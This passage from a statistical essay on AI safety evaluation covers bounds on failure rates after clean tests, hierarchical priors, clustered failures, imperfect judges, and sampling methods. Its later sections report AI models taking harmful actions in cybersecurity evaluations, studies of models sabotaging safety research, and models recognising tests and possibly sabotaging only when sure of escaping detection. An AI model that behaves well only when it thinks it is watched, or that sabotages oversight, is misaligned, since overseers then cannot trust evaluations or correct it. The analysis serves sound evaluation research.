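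Kirk, Souly and colleagues have since tested four more Claude models in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Eight clean, independent records would still leave a bound of 31%. The four new models provide less evidence than four independent ones would, because they share training methods and data with the earlier models.

### Hierarchical models and expert judgement

Statisticians usually combine related records with a hierarchical model, which treats each group's rate as a draw from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from all the groups. In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to AI evaluations at the UK institute. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes the effect as partial pooling, a compromise between treating all test items as identical and estimating each one separately, which gives steadier estimates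 when some items have few trials. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that the estimated effect of turning on an AI model's reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data under hierarchical models than under a resampling method that also accounted for the grouping.

These models work well when the groups contain some failures. If every record is clean, the maximum-likelihood fit puts every rate at zero, and a fully Bayesian fit depends on the prior placed on μ. For example, if each of 20 models supplies one clean trial, the posterior mean of μ is 4.5% under a uniform prior and 2.4% under a Jeffreys prior. The choice between uninformative priors still affects the result, but it now concerns μ instead of the individual rates. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) similarly notes that a hierarchical prior will produce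 estimates for comparisons that the data barely support, but cannot supply the missing evidence.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, take the approach closest to the one here. They group tasks into domains, such as coding, and subdomains, such as coding in Python. Results in one subdomain affect the estimates for others in the same domain, but the domains are treated as independent. They replace the uninformative priors in *HiBayES* with a set of priors and report the resulting range of posteriors. The evaluator has to judge which tasks to group together. If sabotage and the evasion of network restrictions share a domain, the low published rate for evasion lowers the estimate for sabotage.

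Expert judgement can fill gaps in the records, but experts find a mean hard to state because it depends on the tail. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that θ is at most 0.1%, 99% sure that it is at most 5%, and has no firm limit beyond that. The largest mean consistent with these statements is

0.90 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 5% + 0.01 × 100% = 1.54%.

About two-thirds of this comes from the 1% of probability that the expert said nothing about. If the expert can also rule out rates above 10%, the bound falls to 0.64%. An evaluator should therefore ask for the probabilities of intervals, particularly the highest interval, and calculate the bound on the mean from the answers.

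### When the new model differs from the old ones

All of these bounds assume that the new model comes from the same population as the earlier ones. Suppose there is a probability c that it does not, and that it could then fail at any rate. A cap of m on the old population's mean becomes

(1 − c) · m + c.

A 1% chance c of a new kind of model raises a cap of 1% to almost 2%, and a 5% chance raises it to about 6%. Collecting more earlier records does not reduce c.

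Events in 2026 suggest that the cap c should not be tiny. Anthropic investigated incidents in which Claude took harmful actions during cybersecurity evaluations, and judged them more serious than the forms of the same behaviour reported in its earlier system cards. In the later system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to increased uncertainty after these incidents. An evaluator who had set the cap from the earlier system cards alone would also have had to revise it, which would have changed the estimate after a test with no failures.

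### Failures bunched on a few prompts

Even with a sound prior, the binomial formula can misdescribe the test. Language models give varying answers to the same prompt, and some prompts are far more dangerous than others. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts through two small models, collecting five answers per prompt in a first run and 150 in a second.

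| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unsafe answers, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Share of unsafe answers, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 5 answers | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with at least one failure, 150 answers | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts clean at 5 answers that failed later | 790 of 4,923 | 214 of 5,610 |

The short run gave the average failure rate almost exactly, but it missed about half of Qwen's failing prompts and more than two-thirds of Gemma's. In the longer run, 5% of the prompts produced all of Gemma's failures, and those prompts failed about 12% of the time on average.

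*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) separately tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, sampling 876 harmful prompts 20 times each with four temperatures and five random seeds. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts produced responses in more than one category (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance). Even when the model always chose its most likely word, the classification changed for 5% to 12% of prompts, so some of the variation came from the judge or from small numerical differences in the hardware.

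Repeated runs of the same prompt are therefore not independent trials of the average failure rate. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an example with 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while allowing for differences between tasks gives 0.073. By this measure, the 400 runs contain about as much information as 46 independent ones. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) notes that even repeated answers to a single prompt may be correlated, for instance because of temporary server conditions, which would make the stated uncertainty too small.

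The next table shows three ways to allocate 100 trials. The clean-sheet column assumes failures like Gemma's, with 5% of prompts failing 12% of the time. The bound and the estimate allow failures to cluster in any way.

| Layout | Chance of a clean sheet | 95% upper bound after a clean sheet | Gamma-minimax estimate, mean 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, once each | 53% | 2.95% | 0.09% |
| 10 prompts, ten times each | 68% | 25.9% | 0.24% |
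| 1 prompt, 100 times | 95% | 95% | 0.50% |

If the evaluator draws prompts independently from the intended population and uses each one once, the binomial model is exact for the average failure rate, however much the rate varies between prompts. If the evaluator repeats prompts, each prompt's share of failures is a score between 0 and 1 whose average is θ. Qiu and Luedtke's version of the exact rule covers such scores, so the estimate after k prompts with no failures is μ/(1 + √k). A wider Γ can therefore account for the bunching of failures on particular prompts, as long as it covers differences between prompts as well as between systems. Widening only the set of priors on θ would not help, because bunching changes the probability of the data at a given θ.

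Allowing any kind of bunching is pessimistic, and an evaluator who has seen some failures can estimate the actual pattern. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, fit a mixture of Beta distributions to the success rates of individual questions. From five answers per question, they predicted quantities such as the chance of 60 correct answers in a row. On a set of 3,600 science questions, the average error of two such predictions was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 for simply plugging in each question's observed success rate. On a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, their 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide. Like other maximum-likelihood fits, this one would not help after a test with no failures.

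### Judges that miss failures

An automated judge usually decides whether an answer counts as a failure. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the rate at which the judge flags answers to the true failure rate:

flagged rate = FPR + (TPR − FPR) · θ.

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of real failures that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless answers it flags. Solving for θ gives the corrected rate,

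θ = (flagged rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

Error rates measured on one mix of answers do not necessarily hold for another, as Broadwater and Broadwater's judge illustrates. One author scored 200 answers without seeing the judge's labels. The published agreement, precision and recall imply that the judge flagged 73 of 96 real failures and 17 of 104 harmless answers, so its TPR was 76% and its FPR 16%. If these rates held for the whole benchmark, the judge would flag at least 16% of answers. It flagged only 7.5% of Qwen's, which makes the corrected failure rate negative. Nearly half of the 200 checked answers were failures, so they can hardly be a typical sample of the benchmark, and a judge may well make more mistakes on borderline answers.

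When failures are rare, people can read every flagged answer and remove the false positives, but the missed failures remain. With a TPR of 76%, a system with failure rate θ shows no detected failures in 100 trials with probability (1 − 0.76θ)^100, and the 95% upper bound rises from 2.95% to 2.95%/0.76, or 3.9%. To certify a limit of 0.1% with no prior knowledge, the evaluator needs 3,941 trials with no detected failures instead of 2,995.

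By contrast, the Gamma-minimax estimate does not change when a quarter of all failures are missed, although the guaranteed Bayes risk rises by about a third. The rate of confirmed failures has a prior mean of 0.76%, so if no failures are confirmed, the usual rule estimates that rate as 0.069%. Dividing by 0.76 gives 0.09% for the overall failure rate, the same as before.

The evaluator also has to estimate the TPR from a sample. With 73 of 96 failures flagged, the 95% lower bound on the TPR is about 68%, which raises the upper bound on θ to 4.3%. The evaluator can account for this uncertainty by widening Γ to include every combination of a prior on θ and a TPR above the lower bound. The lowest TPR is then the worst case for certification after a test with no flagged failures.

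If people cannot check the flags, the false positive rate matters more. Feng and colleagues certify a model only if its flagged rate falls below a threshold that allows for error in both the test and the judge's calibration. Suppose the limit is a 1% failure rate, and the judge has a true positive rate of 76% and a false positive rate of 1%. The judge labels 10,000 answers, and people have labelled 100 failures and 1,000 harmless answers to calibrate it. A model exactly at the limit would have a flagged rate of 1.75%, but the formula sets the threshold at 1.19%, barely above the 1% expected from a model that never fails. More than four-fifths of the variance behind the margin between 1.75% and 1.19% comes from uncertainty about the false positive rate, so the evaluator would gain more from labelling more harmless answers than from running more tests. Feng and colleagues illustrate their method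 with a limit of 25%, where calibration is much easier.

Souly and colleagues note that they had no confirmed sabotage on which to tune the grader in their sabotage tests, which made tuning hard. For the same reason, the tests give no direct estimate of the grader's true positive rate. The institute could measure one by planting known examples of sabotage among the transcripts, but the result would apply only to sabotage that resembles those examples. Γ cannot account for a grader that might miss everything, because if it did, detecting no sabotage would be equally likely at every failure rate.

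### Test prompts that differ from use

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues borrow the operational profile from software engineering. It is the probability distribution of the tasks that users bring. If tasks of kind i make up a share w_i of use and the system fails on them at rate θ_i, its failure rate in use is the sum of w_i · θ_i over all kinds. Its failure rate on a benchmark is the same sum with the benchmark's weights.

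Larsen's results show how much the weights can matter. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 45.9% of the requests for copyrighted text, which made up 13% of the prompts. Those requests would account for nearly all of the 5.9% overall compliance that Larsen reports. Without them, the measured rate would have been near zero, and with twice as many it would have nearly doubled.

If no kind of prompt is more than k times as common in use as in the test, the failure rate in use is at most k times the rate in the test. With k = 3, the bound after 100 clean trials rises from 2.95% to 8.9%. The evaluator can allow for this mismatch by including in Γ every operational profile within the factor k. But the system could fail every time on kinds of prompt that the test left out. If these make up 10% of use, the bound is 0.9 × 2.95% + 10%, or 12.7%. Without prior knowledge about those prompts, more trials of the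 existing kind cannot bring the bound below 10%.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their method to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because steps that share memory or tools are not independent. AI agents increasingly work on long tasks whose steps do share them. An evaluator can still count each whole task as one trial, but must then run a hundred complete tasks to get a hundred trials.

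### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Souly and colleagues counted how often models mentioned that they might be in a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with reasoning. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with reasoning. GPT-5 never did, but the researchers could not read its reasoning.

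Suppose a model behaves safely in a share g of test trials because it recognises them as tests, and fails at its normal rate θ in the rest. The probability of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − (1 − g)θ)^n, the same form as when a judge misses some failures. If g is 36.3%, the bound after 100 trials without a failure rises from 2.95% to 4.6%. If the judge also detects only 76% of failures, the bound rises to 6.1%.

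The number of mentions is a poor guide to g. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also mention the possibility and then carry on as if the task were real, which the institute often observed. The institute therefore also asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. On ordinary coding tasks, the best model was right 62% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. On the sabotage scenarios, the models did much better, often because the scenarios were more sensitive than normal work.

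Souly and colleagues argue that the test remains representative if equally sensitive tasks occur in real use, because the model will be just as suspicious there. This argument fails for a model that looks for more specific signs and sabotages only when it is confident of escaping detection.

A model that mistakes a real system for an exercise may also take risks that it would otherwise avoid. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude tended to discount evidence that it was operating on the real internet. The share of tests that a model recognises is therefore not enough to determine whether the tests overestimate or underestimate its failure rate in real use.

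Widening Γ is a useful way to allow for test recognition only if the evaluator can defend an upper limit on g below 1. If g might be 1, Γ includes priors under which every system passes, whatever its failure rate in use. When the prior mean is at most 1%, the worst of these priors has 1% of systems always failing in use and the rest never failing. A clean sheet is then certain and gives no information, so the best estimate is the prior mean. The Gamma-minimax estimate after a clean sheet therefore rises from 0.09% to 1% and stays there however many clean trials there are. The guaranteed Bayes risk rises to 0.0099, which is 121 times the earlier value and no better than without a test. Unlike the wider sets for bunching or an imperfect judge, this one protects the evaluator only by giving clean results no weight.

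### Better sampling instead of a better prior

An evaluator could also put the effort into getting more information from each trial, as Kim and colleagues did by sampling failure-prone questions more heavily. Their largest gain, a factor of 156, came from one model on one template for generating mathematics questions. No other combination of model and template gained more than a factor of about 17, and several gained almost nothing. The large gain also required taking a majority vote over 16 answers to each question. With four answers, the same model and template gained only a factor of 1.1 to 1.3, because random slips were then spread more evenly over the questions. For that model, a single value in the template accounted for 81% of the failures, a pattern that a learned sampling scheme can exploit.

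A test with no failures needs a different bound under this kind of sampling. Kim and colleagues draw a share λ of their questions from the original distribution and the rest from the learned one. If the learned distribution concentrates on the wrong questions, each draw may have only a λθ chance of finding a failure. The guaranteed upper bound on θ after 100 trials without a failure is then 2.95%/λ, which is 5.9% for λ = 0.5 and 29.5% for λ = 0.1. A smaller λ makes testing more efficient if the learned distribution has found the failures, but weakens the evidence if it has not.

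*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea within a single prompt. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at fixed points to group the unfinished ones. It gives more copies to groups that seem likely to end in a failure and fewer to common groups. It weights the copies to preserve each group's total probability, so the final estimate is unbiased even if the grouping is poor.

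The grouping determines the precision. In a test with a very small story-writing model, the failure was a toxic story, which had a probability of about 1 in 80,000.

| How the method groups unfinished answers | Efficiency relative to plain sampling |
|---|---|
| Model's internal activity, then a toxicity score | 1.0 to 2.2 times |
| Toxicity score only | 0.38 times |
| At random | 0.18 times |

Even with the best grouping, the estimates from separate runs of 14,336 samples had a standard deviation larger than the probability. The best versions also need access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators often lack. However, the evaluator can reuse the samples if the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story, the best weighted ensembles stayed within about 3% of the reference values. Two methods that had learned to search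 for the original failure underestimated the probability by around 60% at the widest definition.

To find more failures, Broadwater and Broadwater trained a predictor on the text of the prompts and the first five answers to each, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. Testing the top tenth of the ranking in depth found 25% of Qwen's hidden failures and 19% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random tenth. A developer can use these prompts to repair the model, but the share that fail does not estimate the failure rate in use, because the evaluator chose the prompts for their risk.

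Under squared error, we can measure the value of prior knowledge in extra trials. The worst Bayes risk is μ(1 − μ)/n for the observed share and μ(1 − μ)/(1 + √n)² for the Gamma-minimax rule, so knowing the mean exactly reduces this risk as much as adding 2√n + 1 trials. That is 21 trials in a test of 100 and about 240 in a test of 14,336. At the larger size, the best weighted ensemble was equivalent to adding about 16,600 samples. In a long test, even a slightly more efficient sampling method can therefore reduce the risk by more than knowing the prior mean exactly. This benefit is limited to failures that the judge can detect on the test's prompts. If the model recognises every test, neither a better sampling method nor a larger sample will find any failures.
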